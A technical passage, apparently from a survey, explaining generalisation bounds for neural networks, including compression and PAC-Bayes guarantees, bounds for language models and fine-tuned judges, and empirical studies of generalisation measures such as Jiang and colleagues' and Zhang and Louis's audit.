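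One way to avoid this problem is to consider only functions that fit the dataset in hand. The classifier trained on the original set doesn't fit the reversed one, so the comparison excludes that pair. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues proved in 2021 that uniform convergence restricted in this way can explain good predictions in linear regression with Gaussian inputs, including cases where the model fits noisy labels exactly.

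Another approach is to bound the error of a simpler classifier and separately bound how much the original's error differs from it. In the example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves only a few weights, and counting them gives a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this bound doesn't explain why the original classifier works, and that uniform convergence can't bound the difference. In 2020, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy bounded it by other means for examples of this kind, using the fact that the noise weights have almost no effect on a fresh input. That step requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, which nobody knows for photographs.

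The construction also leaves out explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes weight decay, the setting that motivates Ledent and colleagues' bounds.

Some recent bounds depend on the data instead of on worst-case inputs, including Liang and colleagues' bound for two-layer networks. A second version of Ledent and colleagues' theorem replaces part of the product of spectral norms with the sizes of the activations measured on the training set. These sizes are usually much smaller than the product suggests, and using them often lowers the bound substantially, though not enough to make it informative for large networks.

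Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds functions like the one in their example, which are simple on a large scale but have tiny fluctuations around the training points. These fluctuations rarely affect predictions on new inputs, but they make uniform convergence fail. Compressing a network or adding noise to its weights after training could remove them, which would explain why the strongest bounds of the time applied to networks modified in these ways.

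## Guarantees based on compression

The tightest numerical guarantees measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to write down the trained model exactly. If a network with a million weights fits in a 1,000-byte file, its complexity in the guarantee is 1,000 bytes, regardless of what other functions a million weights could represent.

### What a bit costs

If a single function is chosen before anyone sees the data, its training error on n independent examples behaves like the average of n coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, the probability that the training error is more than ε below the true error is at most e^(−2nε²).

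Training breaks this argument, because it picks the function that does well on those particular examples. The remedy is to divide up the allowed probability of failure, δ, in advance. Give every possible function h a share P(h), with shares that add up to at most 1, and allow it to fail with probability P(h) × δ. Solving e^(−2nε²) = P(h)δ for ε gives the countable-hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

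test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

P is a preference chosen before seeing the data, and a poor choice only loosens the bound. Wilson points out that P need not be correct, and that training need not use it.

File size supplies a convenient preference. In a file format that marks its own end, no complete file is the beginning of another, and the sum of 2^(−length) over all files is then at most 1. So 2^(−length) can serve as P. Marking the end takes about 2 log₂ C extra bits for a model of C bits, which gives

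ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

For example, a 1,000-byte model has C = 8,000. With 60,000 training examples, the size of MNIST's training set, and δ = 0.05, the terms under the root are 5,545 for the bits, 18 for marking the end and 3 for δ. This gives √(5,566 / 120,000) = 0.215, so the test error is at most 21.5 percentage points above the training error. The last column of the table uses the size of ImageNet's training set.

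| Compressed size | Largest gap, 60,000 examples | Largest gap, 1.28 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bytes | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 bytes | 21.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 10,000 bytes | 68 points | 14.7 points |
| 100,000 bytes | 215 points (vacuous) | 46.5 points |

Wilson's method for real networks is to train with any optimiser, measure the training error, compress the model, and put the file size into the formula. The program that turns the file back into a network doesn't add to this size if it was fixed in advance, but any choice made after seeing the data does. For instance, picking the best of eight compressed versions adds three bits.

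The bound also passes the random-label test, because it gives no guarantee for a network that has memorised random labels. Anyone who has the images can run a network that memorised 60,000 random ten-class labels and recover the labels, so the network's file must contain them. Nearly all such labellings take about 199,000 bits, or 25,000 bytes, to describe, and with a file that large the bound exceeds 100 percentage points. The same architecture trained on true labels may compress far better.

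### PAC-Bayes: paying only for the precision that matters

Writing down one exact network wastes bits if many of its neighbours would do just as well. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. It replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), a measure of how far Q lies from the preference P:

average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

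If Q puts all its probability on one network, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the countable-hypothesis bound returns, apart from a slightly larger logarithm.

For example, suppose P for a single weight is a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, and training puts the weight at 0.5. If the network tolerates errors of about 0.1 in this weight, Q can be a bell curve around 0.5 with standard deviation 0.1, and the weight takes 2.8 bits to describe. If the network tolerates errors of only 0.01, the weight takes 6.1 bits. A weight that has no effect on the output can keep the distribution P and takes no bits. Solutions in flat regions of the loss tolerate larger errors in their weights, so they take fewer bits to describe.

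When the training error is small, a sharper form of the theorem bounds the gap in proportion to the complexity divided by n, instead of the square root of that ratio. For the 1,000-byte model with no training errors, this lowers the error bound from 21.5% to about 9%.

### From MNIST to ImageNet, 2017 to 2022

Hinton and van Camp used this approach in 1993, training small networks to minimise their error plus the description length of their weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied it to networks with far more weights than examples. The networks had to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 55,000 MNIST images.

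They first trained a network with SGD, then turned it into a distribution over networks by placing a bell curve around each weight. They adjusted the centres and widths of these curves by gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself. They centred P on the random starting weights, so the bound included a penalty for how far each weight had moved.

| Network | Weights | KL divergence, in bits | Test error of the noisy network | Bound |
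|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 7,400 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 12,300 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 290,000 | 50.3% | Vacuous |

On true labels, the smaller network needed about 0.016 bits per weight. A network with five times as many weights had an error bound only about 6 percentage points higher. However, the guarantee covers the network with noise in its weights, not the one that SGD found, which had a test error of 1.8%.

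Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, put compression first. Suppose a simpler network g has q adjustable numbers, each with r possible values, and its outputs on the training set stay within γ of the original's. Then, with high probability,

test error of g ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + a constant × √(q ln r / n).

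Arora et al. (2018) found that networks can be compressed because they damp noise. When they added noise to the input of one layer of a 19-layer image classifier, at 10% of the input's size, its effect faded quickly in the layers above. Low effective rank produces this damping. They proved that when noise has the same variance in every direction, the ratio of noise to signal in a matrix's output is at least the matrix's stable rank.

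Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix has one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.1, and the input lies along the strong direction. If noise spread evenly over all directions has 100 times the squared length of the input, multiplying both by the matrix reduces that ratio to about 2. The identity matrix, whose singular values are all equal, would leave it at 100. Later layers with this structure therefore shrink much of the error from compressing an earlier one, whereas the proofs behind the norm-based bounds assume that every layer amplifies the error as much as possible.

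The resulting bounds were orders of magnitude better than earlier ones, and better than bounds based on counting the weights, but they applied only to the compressed network g. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues later extended the argument to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021).

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) computed a PAC-Bayes bound from the size of a compressed network. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) substantially improved the bound.

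| | MNIST: file | MNIST: bound on error | ImageNet: file | ImageNet: bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 6.23 KB | 46% | 358 KB | 96.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 0.38 KB | 11.55% | 46.3 KB | 94.1% |
| Random guessing | | 90% | | 99.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues used low-dimensional structure to get the smaller files. They trained each network inside a random subspace, as is done to measure a task's intrinsic dimension. A seed fixed in advance generates the starting weights and the random directions, so the file stores only the network's coordinates within the subspace. They also quantised these coordinates, rounding them to a few allowed values, and searched for the subspace size that gave the best bound.

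The reduction in size is large even without any fine-tuning. The fully connected MNIST network that Li and colleagues studied has 199,210 weights, which take up about 800,000 bytes at standard precision. Its intrinsic dimension is 750, and 750 numbers at 4 bits each take up 375 bytes. With 60,000 training examples, the simple formula's bound on the generalisation gap falls from about 600 percentage points to 13.

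The ImageNet result was barely better than guessing. A 46.3 KB file gives a gap of about 32 points by the simple formula, so most of the 94.1% came from the compressed network's errors on its own training images, as compression had made it much less accurate. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) loosened the restriction by giving bounds for weights that lie near a random subspace and adding a training penalty that keeps them close to it.

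### Language models and dependent tokens

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. That probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss has no upper limit. This makes a generalisation bound harder to prove, as does the strong dependence between neighbouring tokens.

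Mixing in a little uniform guessing removes the first obstacle. With a vocabulary of V tokens, prediction smoothing replaces each probability p with

(1 − α)p + α/V.

For V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the loss can't exceed log₂(500,000), or about 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. Uniform guessing gives a loss of about 15.6 bits.

Lotfi and colleagues dealt with the second obstacle in two ways in 2024. The first was to treat a whole block of consecutive text as one data point, which *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) also does. Blocks drawn at random from a large collection can reasonably be treated as independent, although the tokens inside each one are not. Using blocks reduces n, however. With blocks of 1,000 tokens, two billion tokens become two million data points, and the gap is √1,000,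 or about 32, times as large as it would be if every token were a data point.

Their second bound does count every token. At each position, the loss on the token that appeared minus the expected loss given all the earlier text has an average of zero. The running total of these differences is a martingale, and inequalities much like Hoeffding's hold for martingales without independence. The resulting guarantee covers the model's average loss if a new next token were drawn at each position in the training text, given the same preceding words. It does not directly cover the loss on a new document.

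The models also had to have short descriptions. For the first bound, the researchers trained with LoRA inside a random subspace. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that this kind of compression makes the language model substantially worse. For the second bound, the researchers used more flexible structured matrices and quantised existing models after training.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound. In natural-log units, it is

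expected loss ≤ training loss + c ln V + (Σ + √2)√c,

where Σ reflects how much the loss varies between tokens, and c is the description length in natural-log units divided by the number of training tokens, plus a small term for the confidence level. They quantised the weights to about 4 bits each, and the guarantee covers the quantised model.

"Compute-optimal" training uses about 20 tokens per weight. At four bits per weight, that is 0.2 bits per token, so c is about 0.14 for a model of any size. With V = 50,000, the gap is about 2.0 + 0.37Σ, while uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8. The bound is therefore well below the loss from guessing, but its complexity term doesn't shrink as models grow. Finzi and colleagues attribute the bound's improvement with scale to smaller variation in the loss and less harm from quantising. The training loss also falls.

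### Requential coding

Quantising takes at least one bit per weight, however little the weights have learned, so a billion-weight model trained on a handful of sentences would still need at least 125 megabytes. Prequential coding, an older alternative, encodes the training data instead, because anyone with the data and the training program can rebuild the model. The partly trained model predicts each new batch, which shortens the batch's code. But the code must still specify every unpredictable detail of the text, including those that have no useful effect on the model.

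Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, which appeared in July, avoid both costs. Their method uses two models, a student and a teacher, and the teacher normally trains on real data:

1. The student generates a numbered list of possible training batches. The numbers come from a pseudorandom generator with a known seed, so anyone with the same student can reproduce the list.
2. An acceptance rule picks a batch from the list in such a way that the chosen batch follows the teacher's distribution.
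3. The encoder records only the batch's position in the list.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

Someone who receives the list of positions can rebuild the student without seeing the teacher or the real data. Each position takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits, plus a small overhead. For example, suppose the student predicts heads with probability 0.5 and the teacher with probability 0.6. Recording a particular series of 1,000 tosses from the teacher takes about 971 bits. Sending a random series drawn from the teacher's distribution takes about 29 bits plus overhead, because the student's predictions were already close to the teacher's.

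Searching for the right batch could take impractically long, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. The theorem only requires that the short code exists, so Qiu and colleagues draw the batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

In one study, transformers with 100 million weights were trained on two billion tokens of text or image data. The code for each token was 10 to 100 times shorter than with prequential coding. At a fixed loss, larger models had shorter codes, even though the number of weights grew 100-fold. An ensemble of eight models was also easier to compress than a single model.

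For compute-optimal training, the code takes about one bit per weight, and, excluding the smallest models, this figure falls as a power law as models grow. The complexity c therefore shrinks with scale, which it would not do if the number of bits per weight were fixed. If the trend continues, the bound on the generalisation gap goes to zero. The bound was already tighter than one for a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation that does not degrade the model.

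The code length also responds to memorisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the complexity term rose faster than the training loss fell, so the bound was best after about one pass through the data. Random strings and endlessly repeated strings both gave short codes, images gave longer ones and ordinary text gave the longest. The code length therefore seems to measure how much there was to learn rather than how unpredictable the data were.

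The guarantee applies only to the student, because the teacher, the model trained on the real text, has no short code of its own. The student's code also never gets shorter when the student loses something it learned, so the code's length still overstates the final model's complexity.

### Small changes to large models

Fine-tuned models are much easier to compress. If the pretrained model is fixed in advance, it counts as part of the decoding program, so the compressed file only needs to contain the changes made by fine-tuning.

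*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) studies training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and code. The training started from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights.

The model's answers are random, so the data are no longer the only source of chance. They dealt with this by sampling each token in a mathematically equivalent way, adding random noise from a fixed distribution to every token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so they could treat it as part of the data. A model's answer is then fixed given the prompt and the noise, so the countable-hypothesis argument applies. With 64 answers per prompt, the extra term in their theorem increases the gap by at most an eighth.

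A student model learned to imitate a teacher trained with ordinary LoRA. The student could change only 16 numbers for each weight matrix it adapted, and each number ended up with one of five values. The guarantee is a lower limit on the student's accuracy on new tasks.

- **Compared with the base model:** the limits were 9 to 51 points above its accuracy in four areas (maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries).
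- **Compared with the student:** they were within 6 to 11 points of its measured accuracy.
- **Compared with the teacher:** the student kept 84 to 97% of its performance.

The first three areas had between 439,000 and 505,000 prompts, and the limited number of prompts lowered the guarantee by 7 to 8 points in each. The simple formula gives the same figure for a change of about 1,000 bytes. Database queries had 2.5 million prompts and a smaller reduction. Leaving out the teacher lowered the guarantee by 15% on average, and a standard LoRA change to the same model was too large to give any guarantee.

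In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026), Lamb, Torr and Rudner applied the method to models that judge whether another model's answer is safe. They tested five such judges with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on four benchmarks with 792 to 300,567 labelled examples. The guarantees cover both the share of wrong decisions and the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The Brier loss matters when an operator acts on the judge's confidence.

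At this size, overhead can take up most of the file. A 32-layer judge with one trained 2-bit number per layer needs 64 bits for the numbers, and storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds 512 bits. Lamb and colleagues used one scale for the whole model, which cut the total from 576 bits to 80. On 792 examples, the simple formula bounds the gap at 51 points for 576 bits and 21 points for 80.

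Their method had the tightest guarantee in all 40 combinations of judge, benchmark and loss. Standard LoRA's guarantees were all vacuous, even with 300,000 examples, because its files were between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. On that largest benchmark, their method's error rate was 2 to 7 points higher than LoRA's, but the guaranteed upper limit on its error was 17 to 23%. Two-bit numbers gave the best guarantees on the two small benchmarks, and four-bit numbers on the two large ones. On the large benchmarks, compressing further saved bits, but this tightened the guarantee less than the lost accuracy loosened it.

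Compression bounds can also apply to a prompt instead of a change to the model's weights. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) kept the model fixed and searched for the best instruction for detecting hate speech. They used a language model's own probabilities as the preference P, so a natural instruction adds a smaller penalty to the bound than an odd one. "Is this hate speech?" had a guaranteed error of at most 46.8% and an actual test error of 11.2%. A much longer instruction, optimised only for accuracy, had a lower training error (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1%), and its bound was vacuous.

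All three approaches need a preference that doesn't depend on the examples used for certification, and Lamb and colleagues include the pretrained judge in this condition. Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's pretraining text. If the questions used for certification did, the preference may depend on them and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Which model has the guarantee

Most of these results certify a modified model.

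| Work | Certified model | Loss | Data assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Network with noise in its weights | Classification error | Independent examples |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2022) | Network trained in a subspace, then quantised | Classification error | Independent examples |
| Finzi and colleagues | Quantised language model | Smoothed next-token loss | Dependent tokens, each judged given the text before it |
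| Qiu and colleagues | Student trained on the teacher's samples | Smoothed next-token loss | Same as Finzi and colleagues |
| Zhu and colleagues | Student with a tiny quantised change | Share of tasks solved | Independent prompts from one source |
| Lamb and colleagues | Judge with a tiny quantised change | Classification error and Brier loss | Independent prompt-answer pairs from one fixed generator |
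| Madras and colleagues | Unchanged model with a chosen instruction | Classification error | Independent examples |

The judge's guarantee no longer holds if the monitored model, its settings or the mix of prompts changes. Zhu and colleagues' results also assume that new tasks resemble the training tasks.

Two recent attempts give guarantees for the trained network itself, without altering it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal worked with the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. They replaced the activations in one layer with a reconstruction from a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The description length then depends on which features are ever used, about 10,000 of them. Adding the loss caused by the reconstruction gives a bound for the original model, which is better than guessing once there are about 50,000 blocks of text.

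However, the model was frozen and had not been trained on those blocks, so a bound needs no penalty for fitting the model to them. Hoeffding's inequality alone bounds the gap at about 0.5% of the loss's range on the same 50,000 blocks. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this plain bound is tighter, but prefer theirs because it links the guarantee to the structure of the activations.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, use only the training data to bound a network's error. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and add to the training error a term that depends on how many training images fall into each region. For 30 ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million weights, they report upper limits on the error of 40 to 56% with randomly placed regions, and 30 to 46% with regions based on separate images.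 The only assumptions they state are that the examples are independent and the loss is bounded.

With randomly placed regions, the added term is 36.65 points for all 30 networks, so the limit on a network's error depends only on its training error. A classifier could store all the training images with their labels and give a wrong answer for any other image. It would make no training errors and be wrong on practically every new image, but the formula would put its error at no more than 36.65%. The theorem allows the classifier to depend on the training data in any way, so it appears to need a further condition. Without one, the reported percentages can't count as guarantees.

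## Do the guarantees explain generalisation?

A bound can be correct without showing why a network generalises. The file-size formula behind the compression bounds holds for any model that compresses well, whatever made it compressible. A bound is a better candidate explanation if the quantity inside it rises and falls with the real generalisation gap. Nagarajan and Kolter found that some norm-based bounds grow with more data while the test error falls, but they varied only a few aspects of training. Larger studies have since varied many more.

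### Forty measures on thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and computed about 40 quantities that theory or earlier experiments had linked to generalisation. Their main experiment varied batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, the optimiser and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Each of these seven settings had three possible values, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, all trained on CIFAR10. They stopped every run at the same training loss, because otherwise differences in loss alone would have predicted much of the gap between training and test performance.

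To score a measure, they took pairs of networks and checked whether the one with the higher value also had the larger gap. The score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. A poor measure can still score well above 0, and one that records only a network's depth would get 0.36. They therefore added a stricter score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages over the seven settings. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on this score.

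| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
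| For comparison: the true gap, with random errors of about 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The sharpness measure is based on how far the weights can move, each in proportion to its own size, before the training error reaches 10%. The path norm is the square root of the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and the input is all ones. For the two-weight model with prediction a × b, the path norm is the absolute value of ab, so it is unchanged by the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to argue against sharpness.

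The spectral-norm bound tended to rise as the generalisation gap fell, for all seven settings and most strongly for depth. Deeper networks generalised better but had larger bounds. More dropout usually shrinks the gap, but it went with larger norms. Distance from the starting weights also tended to rise as the gap fell, which is evidence against theories in which solutions near the start generalise better.

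The spectral bound carries information about the generalisation gap because it is wrong so consistently. It was the most informative of the norms when Jiang and colleagues used a test that ignores the direction of the relationship. But the bound can explain a small gap only if its value is also small, so this result doesn't show that the bound explains generalisation.

Jiang and colleagues regard their method as a small step towards finding causes. A setting such as the learning rate can change both the measure and the generalisation gap, even if neither affects the other. They tested only small convolutional networks on two image datasets.

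### Averages hide failures

Suppose a measure orders nine out of ten pairs of networks correctly, and the tenth pair is the only one in which the depth changes. The measure scores (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, even though it is wrong about depth. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore judges each measure by its worst result instead of its average.

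They computed 24 measures for networks trained on CIFAR10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each comparison was between two configurations that differed in only one of depth, width, learning rate, training-set size or dataset. They trained each configuration from ten random starts, which gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison and about 1.6 million pairs in all. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation gap was too small to separate from noise.

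For every one of the 24 measures, they found at least one comparison in which it pointed the wrong way in all the pairs. A coin toss has a better worst case. The results for single settings were less uniform:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the data grew. Some that multiply Frobenius norms rose instead, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well when the depth went from 3 to 4 and failed completely from 4 to 5.
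- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons survived the noise filter, because width hardly changed the gap in networks this over-parameterised.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

In both studies, path norms and PAC-Bayes flatness did fairly well on average and products of spectral norms did badly. When depth varied, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure on CIFAR10 that predicted generalisation much better than a coin toss on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several good ones. Most of Jiang's networks used dropout and Dziugaite's used none, so the ranking of the measures may depend on which networks a researcher trains.

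They also use a classical method, the support vector machine, to show that a quantity can predict low error without explaining it. This method finds the boundary between two classes that lies furthest from the nearest training example, by making the weights as short as possible while keeping every example at or beyond a fixed margin. Theorists can bound its error from the length of the learned weights. But multiplying all the weights by ten changes no prediction, so their length can't cause the low error. Short weights and low error both result from a wide gap between the classes in the data. The length still predicts the error as long as nobody changes the weights after training.

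### Why no formula can be tight everywhere

A better formula may not fix these failures. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that no bound can be uniformly tight if it is computed only from the training set, the learned function and the family of functions it came from. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error, with high probability, for every training method and every source of data.

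The idea behind the proof fits in a small example. Suppose there are 10,000 photographs in the world, all equally likely, and a network that can produce any assignment of two labels to them. It trains on 5,000 of them and learns a function h that makes no training errors. Consider two possible worlds:

- The correct labels are exactly the ones h gives, so its true error is 0.
- The correct labels match h on the training photographs, and coin tosses decided the rest. Then h is wrong on about half of the other 5,000, and its true error is about 25%.

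The training set and h are the same in both worlds, so any formula that uses only these gives the same number in both. That number is wrong by at least 12.5 points in one of them. A valid upper limit must hold in the second world, so it is at least 25 points too high in the first.

The general result uses the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. With n ≤ d/2 training examples, no estimate is reliably closer than about (d − n)/(4d). This limit is 12.5 percentage points at n = d/2 and approaches 25 when the network is far larger than the dataset. A formula that is accurate in at least half of the cases like the first world is inaccurate in at least about half of the cases like the second.

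The theorem does not rule out a bound that is tight for one particular network on one particular dataset, and some compression bounds are nearly that tight. Those bounds give stronger guarantees for functions with short descriptions. Fewer than one in 2^1,999 of the ways to assign two labels to 10,000 photographs fits in a 1,000-byte file, and for nearly all the rest the bound is useless. It does well on real data because real labels are among the rare exceptions, and no theorem about networks establishes that fact about the data.

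Gastpar and colleagues proved that letting the formula also use the training method does not solve the problem for methods that learn well. It does work for a method that ignores the data and always returns the same function, because that method's training error is already an excellent estimate of its error on new data.

Their example uses parity rules. Each rule picks some of the yes-or-no inputs and answers whether the number of yeses among them is odd. With 20 inputs there are about a million such rules, and any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose a learning method has a fixed set of 1,024 preferred rules and returns one of them whenever one fits the examples. If the true rule is in this set, the method can often learn it from only ten examples. If it isn't, some rule in the set still fits ten random examples about 60% of the time, but is wrong on half of all new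 inputs. So when a rule in the set fits, its error is either 0 or 50%, and knowing everything about the method isn't enough to tell which.

For methods of this kind, they proved that, for some true rules, any estimate misses by at least 25 percentage points at least 14% of the time. This minimum rises to 32% if the method uses no randomness and has at least six examples. In a version with 11 classes, estimates miss by about 45 points at least 40% of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss between the two possible errors. The result applies to at least some neural networks, because some provably learn a suitable set of parity rules with SGD.

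Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound should name the data sources for which it is tight, or state what the training method can't learn. They accept that others may not care about uniform tightness, since anyone can compute a bound for the network at hand and see whether it is useful. That seems right for certifying a single network, but it doesn't restore the hope of finding a complexity measure that separates good networks from bad ones without assumptions about the data.

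### The fragility audit

Small changes to training often leave a network's test error almost unchanged. A measure that captures what makes the network generalise should not change much either. Zhang and Louis (2025) tested this on a range of measures in *Position*. The table gives the path norm of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on Fashion-MNIST.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm on small training sets | As the training set grows |
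|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | About 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | About 0.1 | Changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | Falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

Test error was similar across the three. After the network had fitted every training image, the path norm continued to fall slowly with SGD and rose about a hundredfold with Adam at 0.01. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps scaling up the network's outputs after its classifications have stopped changing.

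They connect these reversals to implicit bias. In linear regression, the same norm can either keep growing or level off as data is added, depending on the kind of solution the training method tends to find. Changing the optimiser may likewise change how a norm behaves in a deep network.

Normalisation layers can make a network's output independent of the size of its weights. Zhang and Louis proved that, for such networks, any training run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay has an equivalent run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes over time. The two networks compute the same function at every step, but after t steps the second network's weights are α^(−t) times as large, for a constant α below 1. With momentum of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, α can be 0.9999, which makes the weights about 22,000 times larger after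 100,000 steps. Any complexity measure that depends on raw weight size therefore assigns very different values to the same function.

A PAC-Bayes measure based on weight length and tolerance to noise was more stable, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, although test errors on these datasets differ widely and fall at different rates with more data. Stability alone is not enough. The number of weights was among the most stable measures in the audit, but its correlation with the generalisation gap had the wrong sign in Jiang's study.

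The audit also examined the two terms of the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues (2022), which adds a penalty for description length to the compressed network's training error. As the training set grew, the complexity term stayed almost flat on both MNIST and CIFAR10. The compressed network's training error was large, rose towards its test error, and made up most of the bound's value. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound measures how good the compression scheme is, while the original network fits its training data almost perfectly and generalises for reasons the bound doesn't explain.

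The method may explain some of that flatness. The networks trained in a random subspace, and if its dimension stays fixed, every solution has the same number of coordinates to store. The penalty still shrinks with more data because the formula divides by n, but that would be true of any file of constant size. Qiu and colleagues' code length, by contrast, varies with how much there was to learn.

One measure did well in the audit, the bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, which is based on the probability that a randomly drawn network fits the training labels. On two-class versions of the three datasets, it was close to the test error, ranked the datasets correctly and followed the different rates of improvement. It also rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the labels. But they computed it with a Gaussian process, whose features are fixed, so it leaves out feature learning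 and any effect of the optimiser.

Zhang and Louis answer three objections:

- **Optimisers do affect generalisation, so a measure should respond to them.** They agree when the optimiser changes the learned function. Their complaint concerns large swings when the predictions and test error hardly change.
- **Better-normalised versions of these measures exist.** They tested several, including ones that take account of margins or the starting weights, and still found reversals.
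- **The Gaussian-process bound is stable only because it omits things that matter.** They call it a tool for calibration. Where features matter more, they recommend repeating the audit, and would count a steady measure of the trained weights that beat the Gaussian process as evidence in its favour.

They would like every new measure to be checked in the same way, by changing the optimiser and learning rate, comparing results on easy and hard datasets, and recording what happens after the network has fitted the training set.

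### Wilson's case that the old theory is enough

Wilson argues that over-parameterised networks never required a new theory of generalisation. PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds, which are decades old, already take into account which functions a prior favours. Wilson thinks the classical mistake was to measure how many functions a model *can* represent.

The central idea is a soft inductive bias, a preference among functions that excludes none of them. A convolutional network has a hard bias, because its design forces it to treat all parts of an image alike. A soft version would start from a fully connected network and penalise departures from that pattern. Wilson illustrates the benefit with polynomials on three regression problems. A degree-2 polynomial did well only when the data were simple or few, and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial needed plenty of data. A degree-15 polynomial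 with heavier penalties on the higher powers matched or beat both at every sample size.

Learned preferences can do better than built-in ones. Wilson cites a finding that trained vision transformers, which have no built-in convolutional pattern, can respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks.

The same idea accounts for double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Wilson explains the second fall with effective dimensionality, the sum of

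λ / (λ + α)

over the eigenvalues λ of the Hessian, where α is a constant. Eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.01 with α = 1 give about 1.9, so the data pin down roughly two directions out of three. Once a model is big enough to fit the data exactly, adding more weights adds flat directions, and the effective dimensionality falls. In Wilson's account, flat solutions then take up a larger share of weight space, so training finds them more easily, and they also compress better. Larger models would therefore have a stronger preference for simplicity as well as more flexibility.

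Wilson cites the bounds as evidence. Lotfi and colleagues certified an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of weights, and such bounds can get tighter as models grow.

Wilson doesn't think deep learning is fully understood, and lists several things that set it apart: networks learn their own measure of similarity, one architecture works on many kinds of data, and paths of low loss connect separately trained solutions. Wilson also considers it an open question why larger networks compress better. The bounds use a network's compressibility to guarantee how well it generalises, but they don't explain why it is compressible.

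### Learning mechanics

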